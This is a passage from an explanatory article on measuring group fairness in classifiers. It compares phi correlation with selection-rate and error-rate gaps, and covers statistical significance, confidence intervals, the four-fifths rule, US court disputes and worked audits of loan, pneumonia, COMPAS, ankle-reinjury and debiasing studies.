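A smaller share of the women have high incomes, so the base-rate part of the selection-rate gap is negative, and a higher TPR for women, a higher false-positive rate for women, or both must offset it. The results don't show exactly where the reversal occurs. Near that point, the variation between runs was larger than the average TPR gap, and only 18 of 24 sequences of runs crossed zero. The averages for the tightest limit are far larger than this variation.

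A smaller φ also doesn't show whether women gained anything. With the middle limit, the logistic regression labelled 16.5% of men as high earners, down from 24.9% without a limit, and 7.3% of women, up from 6.4%. Most of the improvement in φ came from labelling fewer men as high earners. The men's TPR fell by about 16 percentage points and the women's rose by about 5.

### φ among people with the same true label

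The link between φ and the selection-rate gap holds for any two binary variables, so it applies to any set of people, including only those who would repay. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) also proves the link for fixed totals. The disagreement therefore doesn't arise because one measure is a correlation and the other two are differences.

Among those people, the selection rate is the TPR, so the correlation between sex and approval is

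φ among people who would repay = TPR gap × √( π₁(1 − π₁) / (T(1 − T)) )

where π₁ is the share of women among them and T is their overall approval rate. For people who would not repay, the same formula uses minus the TNR gap, along with the share of women and the overall approval rate in that group. Each gap is therefore a rescaled φ.

| Classifier | φ among all applicants | φ among people who would repay | φ among people who would not |
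|---|---|---|---|
| Original loan example | −0.144 | 0 | 0 |
| Less accurate for women | 0 | −0.115 | +0.115 |
| Leans against women | −0.100 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Too many approvals for women | 0 | 0 | +0.239 |

φ for everyone is not an average of the other two. In the third row it is closer to zero than either of them, because approvals vary more in the whole pool than among people with the same true label. In the first row it is far from zero although both of the others are zero.

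The covariance shows where the rest comes from. Let b be the overall base rate, π₀ the share of women among people who would not repay, and F the overall approval rate among those people. Then

covariance = b × (covariance among people who would repay) + (1 − b) × (covariance among people who would not) + b(1 − b)(π₁ − π₀)(T − F)

The last term is not zero if the proportion of women differs between people who would repay and people who would not, and the classifier can partly tell these two groups apart. In the original loan example, women are 37.5% of the people who would repay and 58.3% of those who would not. The last term is 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.375 − 0.583) × (0.8 − 0.1) = −0.035, which is the entire covariance.

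Charpentier describes the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of a third variable, here the true label. A partial correlation of zero is a weaker condition than separation because the measure combines the covariances in the two label groups. It is zero for the classifier that is less accurate for women, even though both gaps are −0.10. An auditor who regresses approval on sex and repayment, without an interaction term, would get a coefficient of zero for sex and miss the problem. Checking separation requires two numbers, one for each true label. SkewSize, a measure for classifiers with many classes, likewise starts from associations within each true class.

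Methods that train or adjust classifiers involve the same choice. For example, the covariance limit that Alabdulmohsin and Lucic use can also apply within subgroups. A bank can't use "people who would repay" as a subgroup when it makes its decisions, because it doesn't yet know who they are, but an auditor can do so later if the outcomes are known.

The important choice is therefore whether to condition on the true label. Ritov and colleagues treat separation and independence as versions of conditional parity, which means that outcomes don't depend on the protected attribute among people who share some other characteristic. Separation uses the true label as that characteristic, and independence uses none. A classifier can satisfy either requirement without satisfying the other.

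Comparing men and women who share some other characteristic can give a different answer again. In the autumn of 1973, graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, however, there was a small bias in favour of women, who tended to apply to departments that rejected a larger share of their applicants.

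Ritov and colleagues argue that choosing a characteristic means permitting decisions to differ because of it. They consider equal selection rates suitable for sharing out public resources, such as places at public secondary schools, where a lottery may be the fairest method. In Washington State, a Black adult was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. They argue that this figure alone doesn't show that the police targeted Black people, because rates of use might differ, so they prefer to compare people with the same cannabis use.

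Conditioning can also remove the disparity an auditor is looking for. Ritov and colleagues give the example of car insurers that charge more in mostly minority neighbourhoods. If an auditor compares only drivers with the same postcode, and postcode is a close proxy for race, almost any price difference between races can pass the test.

Repayment can raise a similar problem. If women default more often because employers pay them less for the same work, the resulting difference in approvals counts as legitimate under the TPR and TNR gaps but as a disparity under φ. Whether that difference should count against the bank depends on the bank's responsibilities, which neither statistic measures.

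## How large must a value be to count as evidence?

A value of φ or a gap in error rates is evidence of a disparity only if chance would rarely produce one that large. Whether the disparity is large enough to matter is a separate question that more data cannot settle.

Chance matters because auditors usually want to know about more people than they have data on. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, point out that an employer who used a hiring test once, on one set of applicants, would need no significance test, because the two groups' selection rates would be either equal or different. But a bank will use its classifier again, so the auditor has to ask whether the next 2,000 applicants would show a similar difference.

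### The threshold for φ

If sex and approval are unrelated, φ will still differ a little from zero in a random sample of n applicants. Its standard error (its typical distance from the true value) is about 1/√n. About 95% of samples give a φ within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance is about 1.96/√n.

| Applicants | Standard error | 5% threshold for φ | True φ that an auditor would detect 80% of the time |
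|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.028 |

The values in the last column are higher than the threshold because a true φ at the threshold gives a significant result only about half the time. The loan classifier's φ of −0.144 is more than six standard errors from zero. Comparing φ with its standard error in this way is equivalent to a chi-squared test.

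The threshold doesn't depend on the share of women or on the selection rate, but it becomes unreliable when a cell of the table is nearly empty. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to a bank, which approves only four applicants, all of them men. φ is −0.1005, so its magnitude is just above the threshold of 0.098. But if the bank had chosen four applicants at random, all four would have been the same sex about one time in eight.

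### Why the gaps are noisier

The TPR gap uses only the people whose true label is positive, and the TNR gap uses only the rest. The standard error of any difference between a women's rate w and a men's rate m is

√( w(1 − w) / number of women + m(1 − m) / number of men )

counting only the people who enter the rates. For the loan classifier this gives:

| Measure | People used | Value | Standard error |
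|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 2,000 | −0.144 | 0.022 |
| Selection-rate gap | 2,000 | −0.14 | 0.021 |
| TPR gap | 800 | 0 | 0.029 |
| TNR gap | 1,200 | 0 | 0.018 |

The TNR gap's standard error is small only because rates near 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%. Converting each gap into φ among people with the same true label puts the gaps on the same scale as φ for all applicants. The standard errors are then about 0.035 among people who would repay and 0.029 among people who would not, both larger than the 0.022 for all applicants.

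An observed gap of zero is therefore also an estimate. The loan classifier's true TPR gap could plausibly be anywhere between −0.06 and +0.06. With a tenth as many applicants, the range would be −0.18 to +0.18.

The problem is worse when positive cases are rare. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison of true-positive rates by race depends on 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. If the rates were around 50%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.2. The formula assumes that each case is a different person, but these readmissions came from only 38 and 24 patients, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

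Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) measured this noise in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* They drew 50 random samples of the *Bias in Bios* data at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, and trained a separate model on each sample. Most models trained on the smaller samples recognised male surgeons better than female surgeons, but some did the reverse, so an auditor with a single small sample could have reported a bias in either direction.

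Jourdan and colleagues recommend the selection-rate gap for small data sets, where it varied only about a tenth as much as the TPR gap. Part of the difference arises because surgeons wrote only about 3% of the biographies, so the share of people whom a model labels as surgeons cannot vary much. But a sample of 10,000 also contains just 51 female surgeons, and only about 15 of them are in the test data, too few to estimate their TPR reliably.

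### Confidence intervals and the ankle-reinjury audit

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, derive two intervals for the Matthews accuracy score, which also work for φ because the formula is the same. The simpler one estimates the coefficient's standard error from the random variation in the four cells, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. The other calculates the interval after applying Fisher's z transformation, ½ log((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), which stretches the scale near −1 and 1. Once converted back, this interval can extend further on one side of the estimate than the other, but it can't go past −1 or 1.

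For the loan classifier, both methods give an interval of about −0.19 to −0.10. With 100 women and 100 men and the same selection rates, the interval would be −0.28 to −0.01.

Auditors often use a bootstrap interval for error-rate gaps. They draw people at random from the data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and recalculate the gap. They repeat this many times and use the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

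*Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* shows how wide such intervals can be. The study followed 47 women and 49 men with unstable ankles for two years, and 13 of the women and 28 of the men were reinjured. The published rates for its main model, with one cut-off for everyone, imply these counts:

| | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinjured, and flagged by the model | 8 of 13 (62%) | 26 of 28 (93%) | −0.31 |
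| Not reinjured, and not flagged | 26 of 34 (76%) | 8 of 21 (38%) | +0.38 |
| Flagged in total | 16 of 47 (34%) | 39 of 49 (80%) | −0.46 |

φ is −0.46, with an interval from −0.62 to −0.27, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference in flagging. Some of it reflects the higher reinjury rate among men, since φ between sex and actual reinjury is −0.30. The TPR gap has a much wider interval, from −0.59 to −0.03. The data fit both a model that misses most reinjuries in women and one that is almost equally good at finding them in both sexes.

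In the study, the larger of the two unsigned error-rate gaps was 0.384 (bootstrap interval 0.210 to 0.670). Giving each sex its own cut-off reduced this figure to 0.164 (interval 0.044 to 0.431). The study describes this as a 57% reduction, but the two intervals overlap.

The overlap doesn't show that the improvement was due to chance, because the same 96 people appear in both results. A better check would apply both sets of cut-offs to every bootstrap sample and calculate an interval for the change. Itaya and colleagues derive paired intervals for two classifiers tested on the same people, and an auditor could use these to compare the classifiers' φ values.

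Bootstrapping a finished set of predictions also measures only the variation due to which people were in the test set. The results of Jourdan and colleagues suggest that training the model on different people could change the gaps as well.

### Why unsigned gaps are too large on average

The reported figure is the larger of two absolute differences, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if both rates match exactly between the sexes. The fact that the interval from 0.044 to 0.431 lies entirely above zero is therefore not evidence of a remaining disparity.

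Even if a classifier's true-positive rate is the same for women and men, the average unsigned gap between their measured rates will be above zero, because chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. With the loan classifier's numbers, the average would be about 0.02 for 2,000 applicants and 0.07 for 200. Taking the larger of two unsigned gaps raises the average further.

Even if the ankle model had been equally accurate for both sexes, with the same overall error rates as under the single cut-off, the maximum gap in a study of this size would have averaged roughly 0.15. The 0.164 that remained after the correction is therefore about what chance alone would produce.

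Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) prove in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this upward bias affects several common summaries of group differences. One is the average distance from the mean, which for two groups is half the unsigned gap. In simulations with 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 groups, all six summaries they tested were too high.

Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem, because resampling adds more noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance and calculated 95% intervals for the variance between groups. In 1,000 runs, none of the ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true value of zero.

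They correct for this by subtracting the variance that chance would be expected to add, and when bootstrapping they do so for both layers of noise. For a single gap between two groups, the basic correction amounts to subtracting the squared standard error from the squared gap. This would reduce the size of the ankle model's TPR gap from 0.31 to about 0.28. On the Adult census data, uncorrected intervals suggested clear differences in true-positive rates between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

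φ can be positive or negative, so its chance errors roughly cancel out across samples. φ² and Cramér's V are never negative, so chance errors make them too high on average in small samples. If sex and approval are unrelated, φ² averages about 1/n, which is 1% for 100 applicants.

### Groups too small to test

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a classifier treats groups equally, because a group can be too small for any result to be significant. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum size. If a bank refuses 90% of applicants overall, a group needs at least 35 members, and with exactly 35 the bank must refuse all of them for the result to be significant. If the bank refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals.

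In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a true gap of −0.15 in about 95% of runs when the group had 120 members, but in only 9% when it had five. The paper recommends publishing group sizes, intervals and the smallest detectable gap with the result, and treating groups that are too small as unresolved. Auditors can then collect more data, combine groups or examine how the organisation makes its decisions.

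A pass-or-fail verdict is also fragile when the interval contains the pass mark. *Same Model, Different People* compares audits of the same models run under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark of 0.05, six changed with the settings, while none of the other 43 did.

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule for deciding whether to correct the model, collect more data, keep monitoring or do nothing. The rule uses the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a chosen minimum, the width of the interval and the number of positive cases in the group. In their simulations, it reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone, though this reduction depends on the losses they assigned to false alarms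 and missed bias. For an audit like the ankle study, with a large gap but only 13 positive cases among women, the rule would point towards collecting more data.

### The four-fifths rule

With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. In a pool of a million applicants, half of them women, selection rates of 49.8% and 50.0% would differ significantly at the 5% level. An auditor therefore also needs a standard for the size of the difference.

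The best-known standard comes from US employment guidelines issued in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The loan classifier would fail, because 0.31 / 0.45 ≈ 0.69. The rule and φ can rank two cases in opposite order, as these examples with 1,000 women and 1,000 men show:

| Selection rates (women / men) | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | φ | Fewer women selected per 1,000 | Significant at 5%? |
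|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 2% | 0.50 | Fails | −0.04 | 10 | No |
| 50% / 60% | 0.83 | Passes | −0.10 | 100 | Yes |

The ratio compares one person's chances with another's, and in the first case a woman has half a man's chance of selection. φ measures how strongly the decisions as a whole are associated with sex, so it is larger in the second case, where the difference affects ten times as many women. The rule also flags the first difference, which chance could explain, and passes the second, which chance could not explain. Cascio and Aguinis quote a 1978 critique by Shoben that the rule ignores sample size and uses only the ratio of the rates, not the difference between them.

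The ratio also changes if one counts refusals instead of approvals, whereas φ only changes sign. In the first case, the bank refuses 99% of women and 98% of men, a ratio close to 1.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that make decisions about people, illustrates the problem of small samples. In one hiring test, an agent selected 50.0% of candidates with names associated with white men and 64.6% of those with names associated with Black women, a ratio of 0.77. Only this comparison, out of 34, failed the four-fifths rule. The paper calls it a screening result and not a finding of adverse impact, partly because the test used only 24 invented profiles and the rule doesn't account for sampling error.

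One solution is to require both size and significance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examines recommendations by the hiring-software vendor pymetrics, counts adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and a z-test gives at least 1.96. The z in this test has the same magnitude as φ × √n, so the second condition sets the same threshold for φ as before. The first row of the table would fail the significance condition and the second would fail the size condition, so neither would count.

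### A minimum share of variance

Murphy and Jacobs (2012), in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, recommend that courts and agencies look at the percentage of variance that group membership explains, or at the standardised difference between the groups. They propose that a small value should not count as evidence of adverse impact, even if the difference is statistically significant. They argue that this would spare employers and courts from trivial claims and let agencies concentrate on practices that really discriminate.

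For two sexes and a yes-or-no decision, the share of variance explained is φ². If the minimum were 1%, a figure chosen only as an illustration, φ would have to be at least 0.10 in either direction. The loan classifier, at 2.1%, would exceed this minimum, and the selection rates of 50% and 60% would just reach it. The rates of 1% and 2% would fall short, with a φ² of 0.17%.

An auditor could require the whole interval, not just the estimate, to lie beyond the minimum before finding adverse impact. The loan classifier's result would narrowly meet this stricter requirement, because its interval for φ ends at −0.10. With only 100 applicants, applying the minimum to the estimate alone would give little protection against false alarms, because φ² would exceed 1% in about a third of samples even if sex and approval were unrelated.

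The main weakness of requiring a minimum φ² is that it can miss serious harm when an outcome is rare. Suppose an employer uses a classifier to decide whom to dismiss, and it picks 100 of 10,000 women and 10 of 10,000 men. The women are ten times as likely to lose their jobs, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, but φ² is only 0.4%. Even if all 110 people had been women, φ² would have been below 0.6%, because a rare outcome limits how large φ can be. With two groups of equal size, no classifier that picks fewer than about 1% of people can reach a minimum of 1%.

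Yule's Q and Cole's coefficient don't shrink in this way, but their estimates can be much less precise. For the smallpox data in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, the 90% interval is 0.16 to 0.30 for φ, 0.59 to 0.96 for Q and 0.44 to 0.96 for Cole's coefficient. An auditor who sets a minimum for Q or Cole's coefficient rather than φ would need more data to show that a classifier exceeds it.

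### The dispute in US courts

US courts have disagreed about whether a statistically significant difference must also be large. In *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a difference of 4.5 percentage points was trivial when 95% of applicants were selected. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), another appeals court accepted a difference of about one point as enough for an initial case of disparate impact.

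*Disparate Statistics* (Tobia, 2017) cites a count in which six of the regional appeals courts supported a requirement of "practical significance" and three opposed it. Tobia suspects that the real split is smaller, because some courts use the phrase to mean the size of a disparity and others use it to mean how confident a court can be that a disparity exists. In one case, the result would no longer have been statistically significant if two of the people who failed had passed. The court said the difference lacked practical significance, but its concern was the reliability of the evidence.

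Tobia argues that a plaintiff should only have to provide good evidence of some disparity, since the statute sets no minimum size. The size should matter later, when the employer tries to justify the practice. On this view, a ratio below four-fifths can support a claim, but a claim should never fail because the ratio is higher than that. The 1978 guidelines are partly consistent with this, because they allow smaller differences to count if the differences are both statistically and practically significant.

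Eissenstat (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, argues the opposite, that courts should require practical significance from the start. The US Department of Labor also considered practical significance when reviewing federal contractors. Ruland, in *Department of Labor Relies on SIOP Members for Adverse Impact Guidance*, quotes its definition as whether a disparity "reflects meaningful harm to the disfavored group".

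φ cannot settle what counts as meaningful harm. If the two groups in *Frazier* had been equal in size, φ would have been about −0.10, the same as for selection rates of 50% and 60%. The rejection rates would have been about 7% and 3%, so members of the disadvantaged group would have been more than twice as likely to be turned away. The four-fifths ratio would have been 0.95, comfortably above the limit.

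## What happens when both are computed on the same classifiers?

Studies that compare error rates between women and men rarely report φ, but many publish the counts needed to calculate it. The two measures often give conflicting results. A pneumonia detector raised more false alarms for women than for men, yet its φ is close to zero. The COMPAS score has similar error rates for both sexes, but its φ differs from zero because men and women have different base rates.

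### A pneumonia detector with more false alarms for women

*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* audited a neural network on X-rays of 500 women and 500 men, half of each sex with pneumonia. The researchers then trained a second version to reduce the differences between the sexes, using balanced training samples and adversarial debiasing, which penalises a network when another model can recover the patient's sex from it. The study doesn't report φ, so the values in the last row are calculated from its counts.

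| | Original network | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases found (women / men, of 250 each) | 200 / 205 | 201 / 215 |
| False alarms (women / men, of 250 each) | 73 / 55 | 69 / 63 |
| TPR gap | −0.020 | −0.056 |
| TNR gap | −0.072 | −0.024 |
| Patients flagged (women / men, of 500 each) | 273 / 260 | 270 / 278 |
| φ | +0.026 | −0.016 |

Because half of each sex has pneumonia, base rates contribute nothing to φ, and each gap has a weight of one half. For the original network, the selection-rate gap is

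0.5 × (−0.020) − 0.5 × (−0.072) = −0.010 + 0.036 = +0.026

The extra false alarms raise the share of women flagged by 3.6 percentage points, and the extra missed cases lower it by 1 point. A 7-point difference in the false alarm rate therefore yields a φ of less than 0.03.

With 1,000 patients, φ would need to be about 0.06 to be statistically significant. The evidence for the false-alarm gap is stronger but still borderline. The study's bootstrap interval for the TNR gap (−0.145 to −0.006) just excludes zero, but the interval from the usual formula (−0.148 to +0.004) includes it. An auditor who looked only at φ would have had no reason to investigate the false alarms.

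Mitigation brought φ slightly closer to zero and cut the TNR gap by two thirds, but it almost tripled the TPR gap. The mitigated network found ten more cases in men than the original network did, but only one more in women. The TNR gap shrank mostly because the mitigated network raised eight more false alarms for men. φ changed sign because the network now flagged men at a higher rate than women. It was still less accurate for women, making 20 more mistakes on women than on men, compared with 23 more for the original network.

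Whether the second network is fairer depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. According to the study, false alarms can lead to unnecessary scans, antibiotics and hospital admissions, but a missed case can leave pneumonia untreated.

### COMPAS and census incomes

Two older data sets show the opposite pattern. *Fairness by Gender*, a notebook from Elements of Data Science, gives COMPAS results for 7,214 defendants, 19% of them women. A positive label again means predicted reoffending, and the "true" label records whether prosecutors charged the defendant with another crime. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) gives the results of a logistic regression model that predicts high income in the Adult census data. Neither source reports φ, but it can be calculated from the published figures.

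| | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (women / men) | 36% / 47% | 11% / 31% |
| Selection rate (women / men) | 42% / 47% | 8% / 13% |
| TPR gap | −0.021 | +0.019 |
| TNR gap | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| φ | −0.036 | −0.08 |
| Share of the selection-rate gap due to base rates | About 77% | About 94% |

For COMPAS, φ is about three standard errors from zero, but chance could easily explain both error-rate gaps. An auditor who used φ would therefore report a small but real difference in how often COMPAS flags women and men, while one who used the gaps would report no clear difference in error rates.

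A third comparison suggests that COMPAS is unfair to women. Of the defendants it flagged, 51% of the women and 64% of the men faced a new charge. *Elements of Data Science* finds that women receive scores one to two points higher than men with the same actual risk. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) repeats the analysis and also concludes that COMPAS is unfair to women. COMPAS flags women less often than men, so φ is negative, which could give the impression that it favors women. But the difference in flags is much smaller than the difference in recorded new charges, for which φ is −0.092.

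To make a flag equally reliable for both sexes, a court would need a cut-off of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women, according to Elements of Data Science. The error rates at those cut-offs imply a φ of about −0.30, a TPR gap of −0.43 and a TNR gap of +0.30. Correcting the unfairness to women in how reliable a flag is would therefore create a large correlation between sex and prediction, and large gaps in error rates.

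In the Adult results, both gaps are slightly positive, so the model is more accurate for women than for men among both high and low earners, though only marginally. It correctly identifies only about 31% of high earners of either sex. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, another logistic regression trained on Adult had a TPR gap of −0.17 and a selection-rate gap of −0.18. Because gaps on Adult can differ this much between models of the same type, φ and the error-rate gaps are comparable only if they come from the same trained classifier.

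The survey's model for a diabetes data set assigned the negative label to everyone. Every gap was therefore zero, and so was φ by the usual convention. The model classified 76% of the patients correctly but identified none of the positive cases.

### Agreement across many models

Disagreements between the measures on particular classifiers might matter less if the measures usually move together when developers reduce bias. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using eight bias-mitigation methods on 32 tasks. The tasks combined four types of model with data on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs, and the protected attribute was sex, race or age. They ran each method 20 times on each task and calculated the average change in three unsigned measures: the selection-rate gap, the TPR gap and the average odds difference.

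Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the changes in the three measures were positively correlated, so a method that reduced one gap tended to reduce the others. All but two of the correlations in the analysis, which also covered each group's own rates, were statistically significant. But with 256 combinations, even a correlation of about 0.12 is significant, so significance doesn't mean that the measures are close substitutes.

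Much of the agreement comes from how these methods work. They lowered the privileged group's selection rate in 133 of the 256 cases and raised the unprivileged group's rate in 164. Approving more women generally raises both their TPR and their false-positive rate, so the selection-rate gap, the TPR gap and the average odds difference move in the same direction.

Using the average odds difference to compare error rates also makes agreement with the Matthews correlation more likely, because it measures only the classifier's overall tendency to predict positive more often for one sex. In the pneumonia audit, the average odds difference equals the selection-rate gap, so both shrank in size from 0.026 to 0.016 while the gap in true positive rates grew.

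The choice of measure matters even in averages over all 32 tasks. Each gap below is the unprivileged group's average rate minus the privileged group's, calculated from the group averages that Chen and colleagues published.

| Method | Selection-rate gap | TPR gap | TNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.141 | −0.099 | +0.105 |
| Adversarial debiasing | −0.108 | −0.005 | +0.099 |
| Reweighting the training data | −0.061 | +0.015 | +0.024 |
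| FairSMOTE, which rebalances the data and removes biased labels | −0.065 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Equalized odds processing | −0.073 | −0.029 | +0.036 |

Each of the first three methods in the table is best on a different measure. Adversarial debiasing almost removed the average TPR gap but left most of the selection-rate gap and nearly all of the TNR gap. These averages are signed, so gaps in opposite directions on different tasks can cancel out.

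Individual models can depart from a correlation found across 256 cases. *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* reports the effect of giving women and men separate cut-offs in three models. In LightGBM, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates rose from 0.43 to 1.00, so φ must have fallen to about zero, but the larger of the two unsigned error-rate gaps fell only from 0.234 to 0.203. In XGBoost, both measures improved clearly, with the ratio rising from 0.58 to 0.79 and the larger gap falling from 0.242 to 0.135.

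LightGBM flagged men and women equally often, but men in the study were about twice as likely to be reinjured, so its error rates had to differ somewhat between the sexes. Because the study was so small, chance could also explain much of the remaining gap.

A correction can also make a nearly equal classifier more unequal. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied separate cut-offs for each group in eight evaluations, one of them by sex. This reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the initial selection-rate gap was above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap was below 0.05. An unsigned gap that starts near zero has little room to fall, so even random changes will tend to increase it.

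The five failures among the large gaps also depended on how they were measured. Each became an improvement when Narla excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on separate data. An auditor should make these checks before concluding that a correction has failed.

### SkewSize and differences within each true class

*Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) had already combined the two approaches. It proposes SkewSize, a measure for classifiers with many classes, which measures association separately within each true class. In the paper's example, a model recognises female and male doctors equally often, but when it is wrong it labels the women as nurses and the men as surgeons. The TPR gap for doctors is zero. There are gaps in the false-positive rates for "nurse" and "surgeon", but you can't tell from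 these gaps that the mislabelled people were doctors.

For each true label, SkewSize takes everyone with that label, tabulates their group against their predicted label, and measures the strength of the association with Cramér's V. It then combines the resulting values, one per class, into a single score.

With two groups and two labels, V is the absolute value of φ among people with the same true label. For the original pneumonia detector, V is 0.025 among patients with pneumonia and 0.082 among those without it. Albuquerque and colleagues describe values below 0.1 as negligible, but add that this refers to the strength of the association, not the harm it may cause.

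The measure was tested on dSprites, a data set of images of simple shapes. The task was to recognise three shapes, and colour served as the protected attribute. All green images of one shape were removed from the training data, and the trained network was then tested on data with none removed.

| Shape without green training images | V for shapes 0 / 1 / 2 | Equalized-odds score for shapes 0 / 1 / 2 |
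|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 / 0.020 / 0.024 | 0.001 / 0.001 / 0.001 |
| Shape 0 | 0.705 / 0.012 / 0.017 | 0.038 / 0.483 / 0.203 |
| Shape 1 | 0.012 / 0.703 / 0.011 | 0.448 / 0.009 / 0.220 |
| Shape 2 | 0.032 / 0.009 / 0.700 | 0.208 / 0.040 / 0.484 |

V was highest for the affected shape in all three tests, at about 0.70, compared with at most 0.032 for the other shapes. The equalized-odds scores were high for shapes that the network had confused with the affected one, and the affected shape itself had the lowest score in two of the three tests.

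V also rose with the amount of planted bias. For shape 1, it was 0.02 with the full training data, 0.25 with 5,000 green images left, 0.49 with 2,000 left and 0.70 with none.

A value of 0.70 was almost the highest possible in this test. If the network recognised every red and blue image of a shape and missed every green one, V would be √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. V could reach 1 only if each colour led to a different prediction. As with φ, reading V as a percentage of the worst possible case would understate the problem.

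The test is weaker evidence against ordinary TPR gaps than the table suggests. When shape 0 lacked green training images, the network correctly classified 89% of all test images and 67% of those in the worst-performing colour. These figures are consistent with a network that misses nearly every green image of one shape and recognises almost everything else. The plain TPR gap between green and other images of that shape would then be close to 1, making the problem obvious. The equalized-odds scores in the table use a particular method to summarise gaps across many classes.

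V adds more information when the model makes different kinds of mistakes for different groups. Albuquerque and colleagues generated images of women and men in various occupations and asked BLIP-2, a family of models that answer questions about pictures, to name each person's occupation. For writers, one model's average accuracy was only 0.006 above its accuracy for the worse-off sex, but V was 0.26. For nurses, the accuracy difference was 0.358 and V was 0.73. Free-text answers can produce many rare labels, which raises V by chance, so the paper proposes a correction.

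The final score, SkewSize, has a more serious weakness. It is the skewness of the values of V, and a higher score is supposed to be better because it usually means that only a few classes have strong associations. But adding the same amount to every value leaves the skewness unchanged. For the networks in the table, the published formula gives about −0.33 for the unbiased one and +0.41 for the one trained without green images of shape 0, so the deliberately biased network ranks higher. Three classes are very few for such a summary, but an auditor can avoid the problem by reporting V for each class.

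### How test data and measures change the verdict on debiasing

In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) showed that a model's measured bias can change even when the model doesn't. They trained one classifier on the biographies from *Bias in Bios* and tested it on the original test data and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. They balanced one version by repeating biographies and the other by removing some.

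| Measure | Original data | Balanced by repeating | Balanced by removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of unsigned TPR gaps | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The last three measures use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Independence compares each sex's predicted occupations with those of the whole test set. It fell almost to zero in the balanced data because women and men then had the same base rate in every occupation. The TPR gaps hardly changed, because each true-positive rate is calculated only from people of one sex in one occupation.

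Separation can fall when the data are balanced, even if the model treats everyone as before. Although separation also compares people with the same true label, this version compares each sex with the mixture of both sexes, and balancing the data changes that mixture. In an occupation that is 90% women, the mixture is close to the women's results and can be far from the men's.

Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test data for measuring bias. Balancing the data has little effect on TPR gaps, but it removes the effect of base rates from φ, which then reflects only errors. The pneumonia audit used balanced data, so its φ doesn't predict how often the detector would flag women and men in an ordinary hospital.

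*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), a follow-up study, compared several debiasing methods on the same task. The classifiers labelled the sentiment of tweets written in African American English or mainstream US English, and the test data were balanced. With two groups of equal size and two labels, the independence measure is approximately φ², assuming it uses natural logarithms. The published results for BERT, a language model, therefore give the approximate size of φ.

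| Method | Independence | Approximate size of φ | Root mean square TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.045 | 0.21 | 0.267 |
| BLIND, which gives less weight to examples with predictable results | 0.030 | 0.17 | 0.240 |
| INLP, which removes information about the group from the model | 0.022 | 0.15 | 0.196 |
| FairBatch, which adjusts the make-up of training batches | 0.019 | 0.14 | 0.210 |
| RLACE, another way of removing group information | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.142 |
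| DFL, which gives less weight to examples that reveal the group | 0.000 | Below 0.03 | 0.124 |

φ and the TPR gaps rank these methods in almost the same order, with only INLP and FairBatch swapping places. But they give different verdicts on DFL. By φ, it removed practically all the bias, while more than 40% of the original TPR gap remained.

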